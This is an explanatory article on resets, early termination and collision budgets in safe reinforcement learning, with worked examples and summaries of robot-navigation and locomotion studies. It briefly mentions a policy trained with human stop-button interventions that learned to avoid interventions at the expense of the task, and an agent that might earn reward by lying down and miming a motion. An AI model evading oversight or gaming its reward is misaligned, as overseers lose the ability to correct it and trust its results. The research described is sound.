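# Resetting episodes at unsafe states: learning speed and safety during reinforcement learning

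## Episodes, resets and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Researchers have used the method to build strong players of Go and StarCraft and to control robots. An agent will sometimes do something harmful before it has learned not to. *Safe exploration* means gathering the experience that learning needs while keeping that harm low, and a good part of it depends on what the designers of a training run decide should happen when the agent reaches a state it should not be in.

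### A robot crossing a room

In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small wheeled robots to drive across a cluttered room to a given spot. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

The *state* is the information the robot acts on at one moment: the distances its laser scanner measures in many directions, the distance and angle to the goal, and its own forward and turning speed. The *action* is a pair of speeds for the next time step, at most half a metre per second forward and a quarter turn per second to either side. The *reward* is the score for the step, which is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting an obstacle, and otherwise a small amount proportional to the robot's progress towards the goal. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it is a neural network, and learning adjusts that network.

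An action can pay off, or go wrong, many steps later. So the agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k}\, R_{t+1+k}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. The next reward counts in full, the one after it has a weight of $\gamma$, the third a weight of $\gamma^2$, and so on. Faster crossings therefore earn a higher return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ (and leaving out the small reward for progress), a goal 20 steps away adds $0.99^{19} \times 10 \approx 8.3$ to the return, and a goal 100 steps away adds only 3.7.

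The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. Suppose the robot stands before a gap between a table and a wall, and its current policy reaches the goal in eight attempts out of ten and hits the table in the other two, in each case on the tenth step. The value of that state is $0.99^{9} \times (0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10) \approx 5.5$. The agent does not know these odds and has to estimate values from experience. Most algorithms move the estimate for one state towards a *value target*, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Because the target includes that next estimate, it matters how the algorithm records the end of an attempt.

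### How an episode ends

Training consists of many *episodes*. Each episode is one attempt at the task, running from a starting state until something ends it. The recorded states, actions and rewards make up a *rollout*. A *reset* returns the environment to a starting state. In a simulator, the program moves the robot and picks a new goal, but in a real room someone or something has to bring the robot back.

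An episode can end by termination or truncation, which may look the same to an onlooker but differ for the learner. After a *termination*, the learner counts no future reward. Reaching the goal is a termination, and by convention so is a collision. A *truncation* is imposed from outside, such as by a time limit, and the learner should still count future reward after it. Wang and colleagues allow 200 steps per episode. Suppose the robot is still driving at step 200, in a state with an estimated value of 6. If the learner treated this as a termination, it would value everything after that step at zero. Treating it as a truncation gives $0.99 \times 6 = 5.94$, since the robot would have gone on to earn reward without the time limit.

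Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a widely used software library that reports termination and truncation as separate signals, which its predecessor did not clearly do. They illustrate the difference with a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the learner loses nothing when the car is about to crash just beyond it, so it can ignore whatever comes after the last lap. If the finish line is a truncation, the learner drives as though the race continued, more slowly and more safely. The right treatment depends on the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a time limit should count as a real ending if it is part of the task, in which case the agent should also see how much time it has left, but not if it only serves to vary the training experience.

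A termination, which excludes later rewards from the value target, often coincides with a reset, which moves the robot, but either can happen without the other. A time limit normally causes a reset without a termination. Wang and colleagues do the reverse. They mark every collision as terminal but leave the robot, the goal and the obstacles in place, and the policy has to choose its next action from there. The value target for the collision step is therefore just the −10 penalty, which no later success can offset. The environment resets only when the number of collisions in the episode reaches a set budget. With a budget of two, the first collision ends the attempt only in the value estimates, which Wang and colleagues call a local termination. The second also resets the environment, which they call a global reset.

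### Unsafe states and cost

An *unsafe state* is one that the designer has marked as harmful or forbidden. This marking is a human judgement and only one way to define safety. Ray, Achiam and Amodei discuss others in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including the rule that an agent is safe if it can always get back to where it was. They reject this rule as a general definition because it forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

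A *cost* is a number, separate from the reward, that records violations. In the simplest version, which Ray and colleagues use, a time step has a cost of 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise. "Violation" can mean an entry into an unsafe state or a time step spent in one, and the two counts can differ greatly. A robot that is stuck against a chair for thirty steps has one violation by the first count and thirty by the second.

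Safety needs a separate number even though the reward already contains −10 for a collision, because the policy with the highest return may still cause collisions. Suppose the robot can go the long way round the room, which takes 100 steps and is always clear, for a return of 3.7. It can also go through a gap, which takes 20 steps and ends in a collision 20% of the time, but has a higher return of $0.99^{19} \times (0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10) \approx 5.0$. A penalty above about 17.6 would reverse the ranking, but that figure could not be derived from the safety requirement, and it would be different in another room.

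OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, presents the alternative through a self-driving car. Instead of fixing the fine for a collision in advance, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training process raises the fine until the car meets it. The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

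$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le C,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at time $t$, the sums run over one episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The designer chooses the limit $C$. (Some authors discount the costs too.)

In the example room, let a collision have a cost of 1 and set $C = 0.05$. Always driving through the gap has an expected cost of 0.2, which exceeds the limit. A policy that takes the gap in a quarter of its episodes and the long way in the rest has an expected cost of exactly 0.05. It meets the limit and earns more than always taking the long way, but it still hits the table in one episode out of twenty.

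### A limit on the average, or no failures at all

The main objection to the constrained formulation is that it restricts only an average, which leaves a lot open about any single episode. For example, one policy might drive cleanly in 99 episodes out of 100 and jam the robot against a table for 100 time steps in the other, while a second policy brushes a chair for one time step in every episode. If each time step in collision has a cost of 1, both policies have an expected cost of 1 per episode, but the chance of a collision in a given episode is 1% for the first and 100% for the second. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) therefore treat keeping the expected cost below a limit and keeping the probability of any collision below a limit as different requirements, though a well-chosen cost can make the first imply the second.

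The average also covers different starting positions. A robot that starts in the open half of the room almost never collides, and those easy episodes can offset bad ones that start behind the sofa. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) criticizes aggregate limits for this reason and proposes instead that the safety condition hold at every step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar machines, concludes that a policy trained under a constraint still needs protection while it runs.

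There are many formulations between the two extremes, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set them side by side. One simple inequality connects the average to the probability:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}].$$

A limit of 0.05 violations per episode thus caps the chance of any violation at 5%. A limit of 25, which *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites from a common benchmark, does not restrict that chance, because a probability can never exceed 1.

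Wagner and colleagues think that a positive limit suits costs such as wear or battery use but makes no sense where a single violation is a catastrophe, so they set $C = 0$. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, which no positive limit on the average can guarantee. They say that under such a strict limit, earlier methods that learn without a model of the environment tend either to keep violating it or to become so cautious that they barely do the task.

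The demand for zero failures is even harder to meet during learning, because a robot that knows nothing about its motors or its room cannot tell which first move is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about how the environment behaves. Its method, which limits expected cost, starts from a rough model that is accurate enough to certify at least one policy. Avoiding all failures from the first episode therefore requires knowledge that the agent did not get by trial and error.

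### Harm during training and harm afterwards

The safety of a trained policy and the harm done during training are separate quantities, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. For example, a robot can hit the furniture a thousand times in training and still learn a policy that never touches it.

Vignola and colleagues apply the stricter requirement to every policy the agent executes, from the first episode on. They point out that many algorithms for constrained problems meet the limit only once learning has converged. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* goes further and treats problems in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training. Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, consider only the finished policy and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting that contains the damage. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting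 both the average cost of an episode under the final policy and the cost per time step over all of training.

Whether harm during training matters depends on where it happens. A collision in a simulator damages nothing and uses only a little computing time, though the number of collisions still shows how the learner would have behaved around real furniture. On a real machine, the same collisions would cause dents, broken parts and perhaps injuries. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that starts training by flailing at random next to human workers. A barrier, or a switch that stops the arm when someone comes near, would be enough there. Ray and colleagues expect training to move out of simulators for tasks that involve people or systems too complex to simulate well, and they expect that such simple safeguards will not always be available then.

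### What the designer can do at an unsafe state

When the robot touches the table leg, or is about to, the designer of the training run has roughly four options:

- Let the episode continue and record a cost. The robot stays in place, and the learner goes on counting future reward.
- Mark a termination but continue in the same scene, as Wang and colleagues do. The learner counts nothing beyond the collision, and the robot has to find its own way out.
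- End the episode and reset. This is the usual convention in robot navigation: the learner counts nothing further, and the robot begins again from a new starting state.
- Let another mechanism override the action, ideally before the contact. A safety filter, for instance, checks each proposed action and replaces those that would lead to failure.

Designers also combine these options, for example by both recording a cost and resetting. Each option affects both the experience the learner collects and the harm it does while collecting it, and an option that improves one may worsen the other. Designers want to know when each option gives fast learning at an acceptable level of harm. One proposal is to train the task policy for reward alone and leave safety to the reset or the overriding mechanism. This would make the designer's job much easier if the task policy can learn what it needs while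 something else keeps it safe.

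## Why ending an episode at an unsafe state can speed up learning

In many tasks, ending an episode at an unsafe state speeds up learning, even though the agent gets less experience from each attempt. The agent often learns little about the task from the steps after a failure, and it does not have to learn what to do in states it never sees. Both benefits depend on the unsafe states being useless for the task, which is common but not guaranteed.

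### Experience from after a failure

A simulated humanoid can learn a backflip by copying a recording of a person. It chooses an action 30 times a second, and a full episode lasts 20 seconds, or 600 steps. Early in training it falls almost at once. If it falls after one second and the episode continues, 95% of the data from that episode comes from the humanoid struggling on the floor. Most of the neural network's capacity then goes into fitting states from which the humanoid hardly ever recovers at this stage. If the episode instead ends as soon as the torso or head touches the ground, 600 steps contain 20 attempts at the backflip.

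In 2018 experiments with a humanoid character, the benefit of early termination depended heavily on the skill. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible return, policies for a backflip, a sideflip and a spinning kick scored between 0.79 and 0.85 with early termination and between 0.35 and 0.38 without it. For walking, the scores were 0.98 with it and 0.97 without it. Most of these scores are based on one training run each. Better data was probably only part of the reason for the benefit. Early termination also meant that the character earned nothing for the rest of the episode after a fall, so falling greatly reduced its return. Without early termination, training could produce a policy that lay on the ground and mimed the motion.

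Early termination is now routine in this kind of work. *SimGenHOI* (2025), on simulated humanoids that handle objects, calls it a standard technique and adds two conditions. An episode also ends if the object strays more than half a metre on average from its reference position, or if an expected contact between body and object is missing for more than ten frames in a row. *RoboStriker* (2026), on a boxing humanoid, uses a height threshold of 0.25 metres and a tilt of 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) from the reference motion, partly to speed up training. An object half a metre off course isn't dangerous, but the rest of the attempt has little to do with the motion the agent should be learning.

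*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses expected reward instead of danger to decide when to reset. At each step, the method compares the agent's estimate of future reward with the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes, and resets if the current estimate is too low. It resets less readily where the agent's estimates are still far off, since the agent may still learn from a bad but unfamiliar situation. In mazes with long unproductive branches, the standard agent's score dropped to about 60 out of 100 as the mazes got longer, while the score of the agent that could stop early fell only slightly. The method also sped up learning for three standard algorithms on simulated locomotion tasks, though it may make results more variable.

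Using these stops too early in training can lower the final score, because the agent's early estimates are poor. On a task with a four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues got a final score of about 6,800 when they switched the method on after 750,000 steps, but only about 5,500 after 250,000. They also found that a reset alone may not help if the policy has not changed, since the agent can go straight back into the same dead end. They therefore add more randomness to the agent's actions when early stops become frequent.

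The same idea works for language models. In *ESPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems, where an episode is one written solution and a step is one token (a word or part of a word). Their program ends a solution when the model has repeatedly picked tokens to which it gave a low probability and the estimated reward is low, and it counts the unfinished solution as a failure. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 73.2% accuracy on three tests, compared with 71.2% for the same algorithm without early stops, and training used 22% fewer tokens.

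Li and colleagues also ran a control that cut solutions off at random about as often as their method did. On one test, a set of competition problems, random cuts gave 42.4%, compared with 45.3% for no cuts and 46.3% for the full method. So shorter episodes alone did not produce the gain; the cuts had to come where the attempt had failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule sometimes stops a solution that would have recovered.

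### Fewer states to learn

Many tasks need only a small share of the states that an agent could reach. A robot that has to cross a room has no reason to visit the room next door or to lean against the wardrobe. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, turned this observation into a method with guarantees. They imagine an emergency stop, which could be a supervisor with a red button or an automatic trigger built from recordings of an expert. The automatic version works as follows:

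1. Record an expert policy $\pi_e$ performing the task $n$ times. The expert need not be optimal, and the recordings need to show only states, not actions, so video may be enough.
2. For each state $s$, estimate $h(s)$, the probability that the expert visits $s$ at least once in an episode. The estimate is the share of recordings in which $s$ appears.
3. Choose an allowance $\xi$. Remove the least visited states, as many as possible, while the sum of $h(s)$ over the removed states stays at or below $\xi$. The states that remain form the *support set* $\hat{S}$.
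4. Change the task so that leaving the support set ends the episode with no further reward.
5. Train any reinforcement learning algorithm on the changed task.

Step 4 requires new transition probabilities and new rewards. Let $P(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $s_{\text{term}}$ be a new end state that the agent cannot leave. Then

$$P_{\hat{S}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} P(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \in \hat{S} \\ \sum_{u \notin \hat{S}} P(s,a,u) & \text{if } s' = s_{\text{term}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\hat{S}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} R(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \in \hat{S} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

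Moves within the support set keep their old probabilities and rewards. All the probability of moving anywhere else goes to the end state, where the reward is zero for good. Ainsworth and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so zero for the rest of the episode is the worst that can happen. (With a human at the button, treating a stop as a termination can backfire: in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), it led a policy to avoid interventions at the expense of the task.)

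The restricted task is easier to learn, but its best policy may be worse than the best policy for the original task. Ainsworth and colleagues separate the two effects with the notion of *regret*, the total reward that a learner misses over $T$ time steps compared with the expert. If an episode has at most $H$ steps,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \underbrace{\left\lceil \tfrac{T}{H} \right\rceil \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}^*)\big]}_{\text{lasting loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{M}}^{\hat{\pi}^*}[R_T] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{M}}^{\mathfrak{A}}[R_T]}_{\text{learning term}}$$

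Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward per episode, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the original task, and $\hat{\pi}^*$ is the best policy for the restricted task $\hat{M}$. In the learning term, $R_T$ is the total reward over all $T$ steps, and $\mathfrak{A}$ is the learning algorithm. The lasting loss recurs in every episode. The learning term is the reward the algorithm misses while finding $\hat{\pi}^*$, and known bounds on it grow with the number of states.

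If the designer removes only states that the expert never visits, the best restricted policy is at least as good as the expert. If the expert does sometimes visit removed states, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_e) - J(\hat{\pi}^*) \le H \sum_{s \notin \hat{S}} h(s) \le \xi H.$$

To prove this, suppose the expert acts in the restricted task. It loses reward only in episodes where it leaves the support set, which happens with probability at most $\xi$. Because rewards are between 0 and 1, it can lose at most $H$ in one episode. The best restricted policy does at least as well as the expert in the restricted task, and running it without the emergency stop cannot reduce its reward.

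For example, suppose a task has 1,000 states, episodes of 100 steps and an allowance of 0.02, which lets the designer remove 600 states. On average, the expert visits each removed state in at most one episode out of 30,000. The lasting loss relative to the expert is then at most $0.02 \times 100 = 2$, out of a possible 100 per episode.

In return, the learner has only 401 states to learn about: the 400 that remain and the end state. Ainsworth and colleagues cite earlier work that limits the learning term to the sum of $\sqrt{H|S||A|T}$ and $H^2|S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Going from 1,000 states to 401 divides the first part by about 1.6 and the second by about 6.2. With four actions, the second part is still 6.4 billion, down from 40 billion. These formulas indicate how the difficulty scales, but they can't be used to predict how long a training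 run will take.

A loss of 2 per episode may be worthwhile over a thousand episodes but not over a million, because the loss keeps accumulating while the benefit of faster learning levels off. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the restricted task as a warm start before training in the full environment. They also note that their bound is probably pessimistic, since the rare episodes in which a sensible expert detours tend to have low reward anyway.

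However, the bound is relative to the expert. If the expert earns 60 per episode and the best possible policy earns 95, an allowance of 0.02 guarantees only 58. A further theorem covers the error from estimating $h(s)$ with a limited number of recordings, but its guarantee is very weak. In the example with 1,000 states, keeping the extra loss to 2 points with 95% confidence would take about 12 billion recordings.

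Ainsworth and colleagues first tested the method on FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so an instruction to go left moves the agent left, up or down with equal probability. They altered the game so that an agent in a hole could escape, but with only a 1% chance per step. They then turned half of the states into emergency stops, choosing those that the optimal policy was least likely to visit. Two classic learning algorithms converged much faster over 100 trials, with only a small loss in final performance. Removing too many states eventually cut off routes to the goal. The results held up well with imperfect experts, and in practice ten recordings were enough to build a good support set.

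For tasks with continuous states, which can't be listed one by one, Ainsworth and colleagues used a cruder method. They took the minimum and maximum of each state variable from recordings of a good policy and ended the episode whenever a variable left that range. One task was to balance a pendulum upright. Without these early stops, the agent at first spun the pendulum as fast as it could and learned to balance it only much later. In the other task, a simulated two-legged cheetah had to run as fast as possible, and many ordinary policies flipped it over and scooted along instead. Over 48 random seeds per task, the agents with early stops learned faster and more reliably. On the cheetah task, they also ended up with better policies.

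These comparisons don't count the effort needed to get an expert. For FrozenLake, Ainsworth and colleagues computed the optimal policy in advance, and for the continuous tasks they first trained policies in the full environment. The speed-up is useful to a designer who already has recordings of someone doing the task, but much less useful to one who would have to train an expert first.

A support set also cannot detect every kind of wasted time. The starting state is always in the set, so a robot that stands still at the start never triggers the stop. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed but did not test a version that ends the episode when the agent visits a state more often than the expert did.

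### Ending the episode at a violation

This kind of emergency stop removes states that an expert rarely visits, whether or not they are dangerous. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the safety constraint instead, so it needs no expert. It converts a constrained Markov decision process with a cost limit $C$ into an unconstrained task.

The new task keeps a running total $b$ of the cost in the current episode. As long as $b \le C$, the task works as before. Once $b$ exceeds $C$, the agent moves to an absorbing end state $s_e$, which it cannot leave, and receives a termination reward $r_e$. Since the new task has no separate constraint, the designer can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

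Sun and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if $r_e$ is low enough, the new task has the same optimal policy as the constrained one. To see why, sort the policies into those that keep within the limit and those that exceed it. A policy that keeps within the limit never triggers the termination, so it goes through exactly the same states and earns exactly the same reward in both tasks. A policy that exceeds the limit earns some reward up to that point and then $r_e$. If $r_e$ is negative enough, every such policy earns less than the best safe one. (In practice, a very large penalty can also make the agent too cautious.)

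This argument assumes a deterministic environment, where a given policy either always exceeds the limit or never does. Where chance plays a role, the equivalence can fail because the early-terminated task applies the limit to each episode separately, while the original constraint applies it to the average. In the example room, the policy that took the gap in a quarter of its episodes just met the limit of 0.05. In the early-terminated version, a single collision has a cost of 1 and immediately exceeds that limit. With a heavy enough penalty, the best policy then always goes the long way round and earns 3.7 per episode, although the original constraint allowed about 4.0. A designer who wants no collisions at all may well prefer the stricter version.

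Termination also has to do more when the constraint is tight than when it is loose. A constraint is *loose* if the policy with the highest reward satisfies it anyway. Falling doesn't help a robot that is rewarded for walking forward, so a rule against falling leaves the best policy unchanged, and ending the episode at a fall mainly saves time. A constraint is *tight* if the highest-reward policy breaks it. The rule against collisions in the example room is tight because driving through the gap earns more reward than taking the long way round. Under a tight constraint, termination must also make breaking the rule earn less reward than following it.

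Sun and colleagues then estimate how much easier the new task is. Their Corollary 1 covers a special case in which the environment is deterministic and *tabular*, meaning that it has a finite set of states which the learner can treat separately. An agent incurs a cost when it enters a set $S_c$ of unsafe states, and it can never leave that set again. Under these assumptions, the time after a violation is worthless for the task, because no action leads back to it. The early-terminated task replaces the whole of $S_c$ with one end state, which leaves $|S| - |S_c| + 1$ states. The corollary compares the worst-case regret of any algorithm on the original task with that of a suitable algorithm on the new one:

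$$\frac{\text{worst-case regret, original task}}{\text{worst-case regret, early-terminated task}} \ge \frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

If the 600 states in the earlier example are unsafe and inescapable, the ratio is $1000/401$, or about 2.5. Proposition 1 also guarantees that the best safe policy loses nothing, whereas the emergency stop could cause a loss of up to 2 per episode. But the emergency stop only requires that the expert rarely visit the 600 states, while the corollary requires that they be impossible to leave. A robot that has brushed against a chair can usually back away, so the corollary would not cover that case.

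The figure of 2.5 is also weaker than it looks, because it compares two ways of learning on different tasks. The numerator comes from the hardest possible task with 1,000 states, which Sun and colleagues construct with a constraint so loose that every policy meets it, and the denominator comes from a task with 600 unsafe states. On the second kind of task, an ordinary learner that soon finds where the unsafe states begin may not have to explore all 600 either, so the gain could be much smaller.

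Sun and colleagues take their limits on regret from Wen and Van Roy's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (2013), but state them differently. Sun and colleagues give both the upper and the lower limit as $2H|S||A|$. Wen and Van Roy's upper limit for tabular tasks contains $H^2$ instead of $H$, and their lower limit depends on the complexity of the set of value functions the learner considers, rather than directly on the number of states. The ratio therefore looks more like a rough scaling rule than an established factor.

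The upper limit also does not hold for every algorithm. Wen and Van Roy prove it for an algorithm that assumes the best about whatever it has not yet tried. They describe a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. An agent that uses simple random exploration needs $2^{|S|-1}$ episodes on average to find that reward, which is more than 500,000 for a chain of 20 states.

### Experiments with early-terminated tasks

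In 2021, Sun and colleagues tested their approach on mazes with lava. The agent started in the centre of a 16-by-16 area and had 32 steps to reach a target on the right edge without touching the lava. Their method combined early termination with a recurrent network that gives the policy a summary of the last few steps. They added the network because episodes that end early keep the agent in a small part of the maze. They compared their method with TD3, a standard algorithm with no special treatment of constraints, and with two established methods for constrained tasks: constrained policy optimization (CPO), and PPO with a penalty that adjusts during training.

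| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Early termination with recurrent network | 10/10 | 8/10 |

The difference is large even for ten runs, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the resets. Sun and colleagues found that the recurrent network did much better than plain TD3 when the agent always started from the same place, as it does in these mazes.

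Their locomotion experiments are better evidence about the reset itself. Sun and colleagues trained three simulated bodies (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid) to move forward, each with and without early termination at a fall. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the training reward because it would have made comparing rewards between the two conditions unfair. Both TD3 and the version with the recurrent network learned to move with early termination, but neither learned on any of the three bodies without it. The constraint here is loose, so this result supports the argument about useless experience but is weak evidence about cases in which the unsafe route yields more reward.

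Sun and colleagues also tried tasks that permit some cost, such as a budget of 25 per episode for a simulated agent that moves among hazards. They ended each episode at the first cost instead of tracking the budget. This stricter rule still gave high reward and low cost, and in the car navigation task it beat a version in which the agent could see its remaining budget and time. But the rule can fail completely when the task requires incurring some cost. In their example, an agent starts inside a closed ring of costly states and may cross it once. If the first cost ends every episode, the agent never learns how to behave outside the ring.

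### The number of violations

Both sets of theorems concern reward, and neither directly limits how often the agent enters an unsafe state while it learns. For the early-terminated task, a limit can be derived from Wen and Van Roy's results. Their algorithm performs below the optimum in at most $|S||A|H$ episodes. If the optimal policy is safe and the termination penalty is large enough, every episode with a violation is one of these. With 401 states, four actions and 100 steps per episode, that allows up to 160,400 violations, so the limit offers little assurance for a real robot.

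Resets can increase the number of times an agent enters unsafe states in a training run of fixed length. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, and an untrained agent enters an unsafe state at the tenth step of each one and cannot leave it. In 10,000 steps without early termination, the agent completes 100 episodes, with 100 entries into unsafe states and 9,100 time steps spent in them. With a reset at each entry, it completes 1,000 episodes, with 1,000 entries and 1,000 time steps in unsafe states. The resets make this stretch of training ten times as harmful if the harm comes from the impact, as with a fall, but reduce the harm by almost nine tenths if it comes from time spent in the unsafe state, as with an overheating motor. Faster learning can make up for the extra entries, but only if the agent soon learns to avoid unsafe states.

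The stopping rule can also determine the cost reported for a training run. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes early-terminated versions of two standard algorithms. These versions end an episode when its cost passes the limit, so some of the published costs are exactly 25.00. Readers cannot tell from such a figure how much cost the same policy would have accumulated in a full episode.

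## When immediate resets slow learning, and the alternatives

An immediate reset can slow learning in two ways. The agent rarely reaches the states beyond a hazard, so it learns little about them. It also gets no practice at recovering from a mistake, because the mistake ends the episode. Designers can reduce these problems by resetting later, by cutting off only part of the agent's future reward, or by moving the agent somewhere other than the start.

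### The missing experience

The first problem is that ending an episode at a violation can reduce the range of states an agent visits. Sun and colleagues, who end episodes this way in their early-terminated tasks, call this *limited state visitation*. In their lava maze, an agent that moves at random covers a smaller area when lava ends the episode than when it can walk across the lava.

Suppose a corridor has five narrow gaps, and on each attempt an untrained robot has an even chance of getting through a gap or hitting its frame. If the first collision resets the episode, the robot gets past the fifth gap in one episode out of 32, or about 3%. If it can stay where it is and try again, and only the second collision causes a reset, it gets past the fifth gap in 11% of episodes. With a reset at the third collision, it does so in 23%. Allowing one or two collisions therefore lets the robot reach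 the area past the fifth gap, and learn what is there, several times as often.

The emergency stops based on expert recordings also kept the agent in a smaller set of states. This helped because those states included a route to the goal, as the recordings showed. Without an expert, resetting at every violation can keep the agent from reaching states that the task requires. Sun and colleagues added their recurrent network to address this problem. A simpler remedy is to vary the starting position so that some episodes begin beyond the hazard.

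Sun and colleagues don't think the missing practice at recovery is a loss, because an ideal policy never breaks the constraint and so never has to recover. If a violation will also end the attempt when the agent is in use, learning what to do next is wasted effort. But some agents will have to carry on after a violation. For example, a walking robot may briefly overload a knee motor, and a language model may begin a harmful line of reasoning and still have time to abandon it.

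### A budget of collisions

Wang and colleagues directly test a later reset in robot navigation. The robot continues in the same scene until it has collided $K$ times, its *collision budget* for the episode.

The learning algorithm keeps a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which it learns repeatedly. Each record contains a state, the action, the reward and the next state. Wang and colleagues had to decide which steps around a collision belong in that store. Suppose the robot hits a chair at step 40, backs away at step 41 and reaches the goal at step 60:

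1. The buffer stores step 40 as terminal, so its value target is just the penalty of −10. If the target also included the later success, it would be about −1.8, and the collision would look almost harmless.
2. The buffer leaves out step 41, the first step after the collision.
3. The buffer stores steps 42 to 60 as usual.

If the robot had hit the chair again at step 41, the buffer would have stored that step as another terminal collision with its own penalty. Wang and colleagues leave out a step only when it follows a collision and does not itself collide. The robot still makes that move, but the buffer does not store it. Storing it would make the position against the chair an ordinary state to act from, and the position's estimated value would then include the value of later success. In their evaluation, any collision ends the attempt, so the policy never has to act from that position.

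The policy therefore gets little direct training in breaking contact with an obstacle and mainly gains further attempts at a difficult passage. Each reset in this study picks a new random starting position and goal, so even the robots with immediate resets were not confined to one corner of the room, but they lost the chance to try the same passage again.

Wang and colleagues trained each version with 10 random seeds for 50,000 steps. All versions used the same network and rewards. Every 2,500 steps, they tested the current policy on the same 50 navigation tasks and counted any collision as a failure. They ran these tests in the training environment and in one the robot had never seen.

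With $K = 2$, the robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate resets, in both environments. At the end of training, their success rate was 0.96 in the training environment and 0.80 in the unseen one, compared with 0.93 and 0.74 with immediate resets. These differences amount to only 1.5 and 3 tasks out of 50, so the faster start is the more impressive result. The test episodes were also more than a third shorter on average.

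The same trend appeared in a second simulator with 512 environments running in parallel. Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on three kinds of real robot in four cluttered indoor scenes. The policies trained with $K = 2$ reached the goal in all four scenes, while those trained with immediate resets got stuck or hit something. These demonstrations don't give a success rate for real rooms.

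Allowing more collisions before a reset helped only up to a point. Among collision budgets of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 50, the small ones gave the fastest early learning and the highest final success. With $K = 50$, the success rate stayed below that of immediate resets throughout training. A robot stuck against a wall can spend 50 of its 200 steps on nearly identical collisions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that these take the place of more informative experience.

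They therefore tested a filter that stores a collision only if the robot's heading has changed by at least 3 degrees since the previous one. Without the filter, the final success rates for the five budgets differed by up to 7.2 percentage points in the training environment and 9.4 in the unseen one. With it, the differences fell to at most 3.0 and 4.6 points. The filter makes the choice of budget less critical, but it only removes collision records and doesn't stop the robot from hitting the wall.

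The number of collisions in a training run rose steeply with the budget:

| Collision budget $K$ | Collisions during training | Share that the filter discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 231 | 37% |
| 3 | 346 | 51% |
| 5 | 602 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,143 | 79% |
| 50 | 5,587 | 94% |

Wang and colleagues give these counts only for the version with the filter, and none for immediate resets, so we can't tell whether $K = 2$ causes more or less harm during training than immediate resets do. A second collision in the same episode adds to the total, but a robot that learns sooner to avoid obstacles hits fewer later. The trend in the table suggests that immediate resets would cause fewer than 231 collisions. However, the robots with immediate resets learned more slowly, which may have raised their count.

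### Terminating part of the future

A collision budget still treats each collision as a complete termination in the value targets. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) instead removes a part of the agent's future reward that grows with the size of the violation, and it does not reset the robot.

Each constraint $i$ has a limit, such as a maximum torque at the knee. Let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit at the current step, or zero if it stays within it. The termination probability is

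$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\, \min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

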